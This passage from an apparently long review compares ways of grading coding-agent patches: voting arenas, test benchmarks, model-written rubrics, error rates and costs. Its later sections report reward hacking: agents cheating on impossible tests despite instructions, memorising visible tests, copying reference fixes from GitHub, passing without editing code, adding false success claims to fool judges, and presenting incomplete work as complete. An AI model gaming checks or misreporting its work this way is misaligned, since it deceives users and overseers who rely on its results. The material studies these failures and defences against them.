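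The model adds up leads across pairs. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, it predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared A and C. This lets an arena rank dozens of systems without many votes on every pair. The prediction can fail if C is strong at tasks where A is weak.

The table shows how many direct votes between two systems would give an 80% chance of detecting a lead at the usual 5% significance level. Votes against other systems also add information, so an arena can detect the same lead with fewer direct votes.

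| Lead in Elo points | Chance of winning | Direct votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 9,500 |
| 35 | 55% | 780 |
| 70 | 60% | 200 |
| 140 | 69% | 50 |

### Copilot Arena: votes inside a code editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes through an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. When a programmer pauses, the extension shows two suggested continuations of the code. Pressing Tab accepts the top one, Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one, and continuing to type rejects both. Accepting a suggestion counts as a vote, so voting takes almost no extra work. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The total had passed 25,000 by April 2025, according to AIhub (2025).

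The requests came from people doing their own work, in 103 programming languages, and only 18% were algorithm problems like those in many benchmarks. DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the ranking. The kind of task affected win rates more than the programming language did. When Chi and colleagues compared website and server code with algorithm problems, 28 of a possible 90 win rates changed substantially, but only six did when they compared Python with other languages.

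Chi and colleagues found that their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the coding votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two models at once, but 0.10 or lower with three test-based benchmarks. They take this as a sign that votes measure something that tests don't.

Ten models are too few to establish that. With ten models, a rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.10 runs from −0.57 to 0.69, and for 0.62 it runs from about zero to 0.90. Even if the difference is real, it may come from the tasks, since the benchmarks consist mostly of short, self-contained problems, while Copilot Arena's users wanted a few lines that fit into an existing file.

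### Voting on programs that run

It's hard to tell from reading two programs which one works. In WebDev Arena, which the company Arena (formerly LMArena) launched in December 2024, users ask two models for a web application such as a chess game, try out both versions and vote for the one they prefer. Arena reported over 80,000 votes, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in first place and winning 76% of the time on average.

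Many of the votes were on answers to sample requests that Arena displayed on its main screen. Removing repeated requests cut one dataset from 103,096 votes to 61,473, but only a few models changed rank.

The operator's instructions had a bigger effect. WebDev Arena required models to return their code in a fixed format, with separate fields for items such as the code and the packages it needs. When Arena tried several models without this requirement, their ratings rose by 13 to 89 points. An 89-point gain raises a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 63%. A model's rating can therefore depend on how well it handles the arena's format as well as on how well it programs.

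*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to ten languages and eight environments, including games, diagrams and ordinary scripts. Users can run both programs, interact with them and edit the code before they vote. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from 14,123 conversations, using only those in which the user had exchanged at least two messages with the models and the code had run. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked above the other eight models.

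Zhuo and colleagues plausibly argue that people often misjudge code they haven't run, but their main experiment on this used model judges instead of voters. When the judges could see the programs' output, GPT-4o's agreement with the users' votes rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 56.7% to 62.3%. The users had also seen that output when they voted, so the experiment shows that what appeared on the screen influenced the votes, but not that running the code made them more accurate.

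### Speed, position and style

Users of Copilot Arena were less likely to accept either suggestion if they had to wait longer. Copilot Arena and BigCodeArena both hold back the faster answer until the slower one is ready, so that neither model wins by finishing first.

Arena Mode, a feature of Cognition's code editor, instead lets users vote for an answer as soon as it arrives. *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* gives the results of the first week, with 40,000 votes. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both did better when set to reason less. Cognition's explanation is that "the people want speed". Someone waiting for an agent may well want a ranking that includes speed, but for judging the quality of the code, it's better to hold the faster answer back.

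Votes also depend on the order of the suggestions. Copilot Arena's users chose the top one 86% of the time. The order was random, so the bias favored no model, but it was strong enough to make real differences between models look smaller. Suppose that 72% of voters always take the top suggestion, while the other 28% compare the two carefully and choose the top one half the time, which gives the same 86% overall. A model that the careful voters prefer 70% of the time would then win only 56% of all votes, and its Elo lead would shrink from 147 points to 39.

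Chi and colleagues found that users took a median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion, so they probably weren't pressing Tab automatically. They may have read the first suggestion, found it good enough and never looked at the second.

An arena can estimate such a bias together with the strengths by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = *β*_A − *β*_B + *γx*

Here *x* is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if A is on the right, and *γ* is the size of the bias. If *γ* is 0.2, A wins 55% of the time on the left and 45% on the right against an equally strong model. With *γ* in the formula, the fitted strengths no longer include the advantage of being on the left.

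Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a similar correction from May 2026. Arena had started turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and it found that voters in those comparisons favored the answer on the left. A model also had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its text, vision, search and document rankings, but the announcement doesn't mention the coding ranking. Arena also discards votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns and votes in which a model revealed its identity.

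There is much less evidence on how length and appearance affect votes on code. Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026), which announced Arena Mode, warns that people in web-based arenas often run one quick test and judge by superficial formatting. An operator can add terms for length and formatting, as they can for position, but these are harder to interpret. A program may be longer because it handles more cases, and correcting for length would then remove part of a real advantage. Similarly, when a user asks for a website, its appearance is part of what they asked for.

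### Agents that edit a whole repository

Arena Mode, which Cognition launched in January 2026, runs two agents side by side on the user's own project. The user can send follow-up requests to both agents or to each separately before choosing one. The chosen agent's work becomes the starting point for the next request. People use Arena Mode to fix bugs, run commands and ask questions about the code, so not all votes are about patches.

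Cognition stopped updating the ranking on June 30, 2026. Some of the final ratings were:

| Model | Rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,098 | ±14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,081 | ±19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,031 | ±23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,015 | ±30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,011 | ±18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 959 | ±27 |

GPT-5.2 finished 52 points ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex, a gap outside their margins of error, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher on SWE-Lancer's browser tests. The votes also reflect speed and how well an agent answers questions, and the models may have run at different reasoning settings, so the two rankings may differ for reasons other than whose patches work.

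Early results from an arena can be misleading. After the first week, Cognition announced that Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Opus 4.5 with statistical significance and that Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5.2. In the final table, those leads are 17 and 4 points, both within the margins of error. Cognition's own model, SWE-1.5, also did well in the first week, which the company admitted looked awkward, but the final table doesn't include the model.

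Other projects are closer to a maintainer's routine but have published few results. In neulab's *OpenHands PR Arena*, a developer labels a real issue in a project, waits 10 to 20 minutes for two agents to fix it and picks one of the fixes, which then becomes a pull request. In SWE-Arena's *SWE-Agent-Arena*, two command-line agents do the same task in separate repositories, and the voter sees both diffs. The *SWE-Agent-Arena* leaderboard has no entries yet. *SWE-Duel* (2026) applies the Bradley–Terry model to agents without voters by having them challenge each other in 15 popular repositories.

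A private arena can help a company choose an assistant because its engineers would compare agents on the company's own code, with the requests they would make anyway. If they prefer one agent 60% of the time, about 200 votes would probably be enough to detect the preference, though the company would need more if most of the votes came from a few people. Chi and colleagues point out that a user can also give credit to a suggestion that is slightly wrong but still useful, whereas a test would fail it.

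### Defects that voters don't see

A rating doesn't measure how often a system's code works. In WebDev Arena, 18% of votes were for "both bad", often because the application didn't build or lacked a package it needed. BigCodeArena counts such a vote as a tie, so two broken programs affect the ratings the same way as two excellent ones. If every system wrote twice as many faulty patches, the ratings could stay the same.

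Trying a program also reveals only some of its faults. Someone voting on a login page might enter one correct password and one wrong one, and would not notice a timing flaw like the one in the SusVibes password task. If two agents' pages look and behave alike, users will split their votes about evenly, even if one agent leaves such a flaw in every page and the other never does.

Reading the code could expose more faults, but that takes time. Copilot Arena's users took a median of seven seconds to choose between suggestions that were at most 20 lines long by default. Two patches as long as DeepSWE's average reference patch would total more than 1,300 lines, and they might use completely different designs. The voter would have to understand both designs and how each fits the rest of the project. METR's maintainers judged one patch at a time and still rejected about a third of the patches their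 own projects had merged. A user in a hurry is more likely to try the application, skim the agents' closing messages and vote.

### Ranking agents without pairwise votes

Arena no longer relies on pairwise votes to rank agents. In Agent Arena, which Arena (2026) introduced in June, each user works with one agent, and the site chooses the model at random. Random assignment gives all models a similar mix of users and tasks, so Arena can attribute differences in average results to the models. The user also has only one piece of work to check.

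The first version combined five measures:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

In one week, people gave the agents 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 8.9% were debugging. According to Arena, since August 2026 users have also been able to connect a GitHub repository, watch the diff as the agent works and open a pull request. This makes the arena the newest large one for agents that edit repositories, although its overall ranking also covers research, planning and other work.

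Measures like these can reward the wrong thing. Until September 2026, the score for carrying out corrections covered only what an agent did after a user corrected it, so an agent had to make a mistake before it could earn credit, and more mistakes gave it more chances. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

A user's approval can be mistaken in the same way as a vote. Arena found that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as complete instead of telling the user what was missing. A user who believes such a report may mark the task as a success.

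## Cost, reliability and resistance to shortcuts compared

The table compares the ten cases. "Missing" means that no published figure is available.

| Case | Needs | Measures | Setup cost | Cost per patch | Best evidence of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | A running application and engineers to write browser tests | What a user can do | Missing | 3–4 minutes of computing | One model passes 81.4% of tasks; error rates missing |
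| UTBoost, SWE-ABS, SWE-Bench Pro | Existing tests, a build and a reference patch | Behaviour, with more tests or fuller descriptions | $1.60–2.50 per task for new tests, plus human review | A test run; price missing | Manual inspection found 53 of 500 SWE-ABS tasks with tests that copied the reference patch |
| DeepSWE, ExpertCrowd-SWE | Engineers to write tasks and tests, and a build | Behaviour the description asks for | Missing | A test run; price missing | DeepSWE's maker reports 0.3% false passes and 1.1% false rejections; ExpertCrowd-SWE's rates missing |
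| Commit0, FeatureBench | A mature test suite and a build | How much deleted behaviour the agent restores | About 3 minutes of human work per project for FeatureBench; model costs missing | A test run; price missing | The original code passes; error rates missing |
| METR's study | Active maintainers | Whether they would merge the patch | Missing | A maintainer's time; hours missing | Maintainers accepted 68% of reference patches |
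| FrontierCode | Maintainers to write criteria, and a build | Whether the patch meets their written standards | Over 40 hours per task | Tests and model calls; price missing | Its maker reports 81% fewer errors than other benchmarks; the rates behind this are missing |
| Agentic rubrics | The request and the repository | Requirements a model can check by reading | $0.25 per task | Half a cent | AUROC of 0.826 against test results |
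| sudo L7 | Engineers' rubrics and a working container | The patch, the agent's conduct and its report | Missing | One agent run; price missing | Other models agreed with an engineer on 85–86% of criteria; figure for the actual grader missing |
| Static analysis | Source code and scanners | Warnings and code structure | Close to zero | Close to zero | Manual checks confirmed between 7% and 100% of findings, depending on the agent |
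| Arenas | Users and two agents per request | Which result users prefer | Missing | Two agent runs and a user's time | Margins of error for ratings; no measure of correctness |

### How the number of patches changes the price

Setups differ enormously in cost. Lu and colleagues needed over 6,000 hours of expert work for FrontierCode's 150 tasks. At the prices Gerek and colleagues paid, having a model write rubrics for 150 tasks would cost about $40, and scoring 40 patches per task would cost another $30. Those prices come from small bug fixes, and longer patches cost more to judge. They also depend on prompt caching, a discount for text the model has recently processed. Without it, the median rubric would have cost $1.16 instead of $0.25.

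A grader that costs *S* to set up for a task and *c* per patch costs *S* + *cN* for *N* patches. The next table assumes that an hour of expert time costs $100, a maintainer reviews a patch in 30 minutes, and finished tests cost nothing to run.

| Patches per task | Tests that took 40 hours to write | Maintainer's review | Model-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4,000 | $250 | $0.28 |
| 80 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0.65 |
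| 1,000 | $4,000 | $50,000 | $5.25 |

Under these assumptions, reviewing patches by hand costs less than writing tests when there are fewer than 80 patches per task. METR's maintainers reviewed about three AI-written patches per task, so writing new tests would have made little financial sense. A benchmark that runs 20 models five times each produces 100 patches per task, so writing tests is cheaper.

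The rubric costs least in every row. The tests would become as cheap as the rubric only at about 800,000 patches per task, so paying experts is justified only if it produces better verdicts.

Repairing old tasks takes far less work than writing new ones. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the benchmark's 731 public tasks, or about 33 minutes per task. The project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Whenever an engineer corrected a description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch had to solve the task from the new text and pass the hidden tests. This is a good check for false rejections, and few other benchmarks have one. The work was quick partly because the engineers didn't write new tests, so they had to discard most tasks with weak tests.

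Another option is to audit patches that have already passed. Yao and colleagues' TestJack audit writes new tests for each passing patch. They spent $4,037 on a cheaper version that examines only a sample of patches and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. They put the saving at 84.6%, which implies that the full audit costs about $9 per passing patch and the cheaper one about $1.40. The cheaper version caught 72.4% of the patches that the full audit rejected. But the full audit had accepted about half of the patches that the cheaper version rejected, so the cheaper version is better for finding suspicious patches than for deciding scores.

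### Agreement is not an error rate

The numbers in the table's last column aren't interchangeable because they come from different kinds of evidence. The rubrics' AUROC of 0.826 measures agreement with test results, so a better rubric can get a worse result if the tests are wrong. In django-14122, for example, Gru's faulty patch passed the tests but received a rubric score of only 0.083. That low score counts against the rubric whenever a failed patch for the same task scored higher.

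The 85% for sudo L7 is agreement on individual criteria, so it doesn't measure how often a whole attempt gets the wrong result. This measure avoids the faults of inherited tests, but engineers also make mistakes and can share a model's blind spots.

An error rate does measure wrong results, provided that someone can establish which patches are valid. Let *p* be the share of patches that are valid, *r* the share of valid patches that the grader rejects, and *f* the share of wrong patches that it accepts. The formula used for METR's maintainers then becomes

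observed pass rate = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60% (*p*), and the grader rejects 24% of valid patches (*r*) and accepts 8.5% of wrong ones (*f*). Then 45.6% of all patches are valid and pass, and 3.4% are wrong and pass. The observed pass rate is 49%, which is 11 percentage points below the true success rate, and about 7% of the passing patches are wrong.

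The values for *r* and *f* are Datacurve's figures for SWE-Bench Pro, but Datacurve probably calculated them as shares of all runs. In that case, with *p* still at 60%, *r* would be 40% and *f* about 21%. The observed pass rate would fall only to 44.5%, but 19% of the passes would be wrong. Anyone who publishes an error rate should therefore state what it is a percentage of.

If *r* and *f* are the same for two agents, the formula gives a measured gap equal to the true gap multiplied by 1 − *r* − *f*. With *r* at 24% and *f* at 8.5%, a ten-point gap is measured as 6.75 points, but the order stays the same. If the rates differ between agents, the order can change. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time, but one has memorized arbitrary names from the original fixes, so the tests reject only 10% of its valid patches instead of 24%. It will score 57.4% and the other 49%.

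### Makers' figures and outside audits

Many of the published error rates come from the company that made the grader. Datacurve measured DeepSWE's errors, Cognition measured FrontierCode's, and Surge AI chose and tested the grader for sudo L7. These companies have the best access to their own data, but they also choose the sample, what counts as an error and what to publish.

DeepSWE is the best case for comparing a maker's false-pass figure with outside ones. Its maker, Datacurve, put false passes at 0.3% of all runs. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of 2,848 passing patches. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

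The two outside audits are closer than they look. In Rajan's, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference patch on something the task description required, according to the model that wrote the checks. Two other model reviews both found 47 of these patches wrong. A stricter review of the 47 confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9% of all the patches), found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Yao and colleagues, whose figure is 43.5%, rely on a single reviewing agent. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from how readily each audit counts a difference as an error, although the audits also used different versions of DeepSWE and different sets of patches. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. People would have to review a random sample of the 542 to narrow the range.

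In the same audit, Yao and colleagues rejected 29.2% of passing patches on SWE-Bench Pro and 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified's tasks are much smaller than DeepSWE's, which leaves fewer requirements for a patch to miss, so its low rate doesn't show that it has the best tests.

### Experiments with agents that game tests

An agent can also earn a false pass on purpose. Deliberate shortcuts are usually hard to tell from honest mistakes, but ImpossibleBench, a collection of problems, makes the difference clear. Each problem's visible tests include one wrong expected value, so a correct solution always fails a test and an agent can pass them all only by cheating.

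*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used these problems in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The instructions prohibited cheating and let agents stop and report a problem instead. Some agents still cheated, and the cheating spread to others. Letting agents see one another's results during an evaluation may therefore lead to more shortcuts.

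*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and hidden tests on 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check whether they work together, as the specification requires. Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but hidden scores were often far lower, with gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

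Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but that term is too broad. They did find deliberate exploits, including a program that had memorised the visible tests. But an agent that tries and fails to make two features work together produces the same gap, and weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if many of the failures were honest mistakes. The size of the gap matters more than its cause to someone deciding whether to trust a visible test suite.

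Shortcuts also get into training data. Rajan examined patches that developers had chosen for training an open coding model because the patches passed their tasks' tests. Of 873 patches that differed from the recorded fix, a model review judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong, and other reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. Some of the wrong patches were deliberate shortcuts, and others were incomplete fixes. Rajan didn't measure whether training on them made the model worse.

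### Models trained against rubric judges

If a judge's verdicts are the reward in training, the model gets thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of how well models follow instructions, a model in training began adding claims of success to its answers, which misled the judge. The researchers added two criteria that told the judge to look for such attempts, and they report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

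The most detailed measurements come from medicine and science. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model with one judge and had three stronger judges from different companies check the results. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

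The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many.

Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't fix gaps in the rubrics. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. A coding rubric that rewards added features and never penalises needless code could have the same effect, though nobody in these experiments trained a model on patches.

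To prevent shortcuts, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on one fixed template. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a judge known biases so that researchers can test whether a detector identifies when a model starts to exploit them.

### Four defences

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from fitting its code to them, and SpecBench suggests that this matters most for large programs. It doesn't make the tests more thorough. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack DeepSWE's tasks, once with access to the tests and once without, and confirmed that a wrong patch passed in 9 of 112 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, the attacks succeeded in only 2 of 62 tasks, both times after the attacker had read the tests.

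Control patches can find weak tests before an agent does, but checking only the reference patch and an empty patch isn't enough. In all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails, yet Rajan's attacker got a wrong patch past the tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. For each of those patches, Rajan added a test that rejects it and accepts the reference patch, so it is now useful as a control.

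Controls also become outdated as models improve. On 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan counted how often an attacker's patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference patch on an input the issue mentions. This happened in 8% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and about 22% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Isolation protects the grading process. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. Once they blocked the site, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. They also showed that an agent could get full marks without editing any source code if the tests ran in the container it had just used, so they now apply each patch to a clean copy. Vrdoljak and colleagues keep the reference solution and grader in a part of the container that the agent can't read. Isolation doesn't help if the shortcut is in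 the patch, since the clean copy will contain it too.

Mixed evidence means requiring a patch to pass several different graders. Suppose two graders each accept 20% of wrong patches and reject 10% of valid ones, and their errors are independent. If a patch has to pass both, the pair accepts only 4% of wrong patches but rejects 19% of valid ones. The drop in wrong patches accepted is smaller if both graders tend to miss the same errors, as two models reading the same vague description might.

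When graders disagree about something a program can check, running the code should settle it. Rajan asked a model judge whether newly written tests would block particular wrong patches, then ran the tests. Even after Rajan discarded tests that failed on the reference patch, 16 of the judge's 42 checkable approvals (38%) were wrong.

### Choosing a grader for the job

A public ranking grades many patches per task, which can justify paying experts to write the tests. Companies that sell models care about the results, so they have a reason to look for weaknesses in the grading. The best basis is hidden tests written from the task description and run in a clean container with no access to the original fix. The ranking's makers should add wrong patches as controls and have a second engineer solve each task from the description alone. An outside group should then audit a random sample of passes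 and failures and publish the error rates beside the scores. At TestJack's price, a first check of 300 passing patches would cost about $2,700, and people would still need to review the disputed ones.

A company choosing an agent for its own repository has far fewer patches to grade, and its engineers know what they would accept. It can start with a syntax check, a security scanner and whatever existing tests still run, then use rubrics for the rest. For three agents and 50 past changes, three rubrics per task would cost about $38, and scoring every patch against all three would cost about $2. Engineers could then spend 20 hours reviewing 40 patches, at half an hour each, without knowing which agent wrote them. Some of the 40 should be patches on which the graders disagree. The rest should be a random sample, because a judge and a test suite can both give the same wrong verdict.

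A training reward needs the strongest protection against shortcuts, because training reinforces whatever the grader accepts. Hidden tests in a clean container should determine most of the reward, and developers should repair or remove any task that accepts a known wrong patch. Rubrics can add credit for qualities that tests miss, preferably with a strong judge and criteria that vary during training. Developers also need a separate measure of quality that never affects the reward, so that they can stop training when quality falls. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the weaker judge, the model's score on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gains, although its training reward had kept rising.
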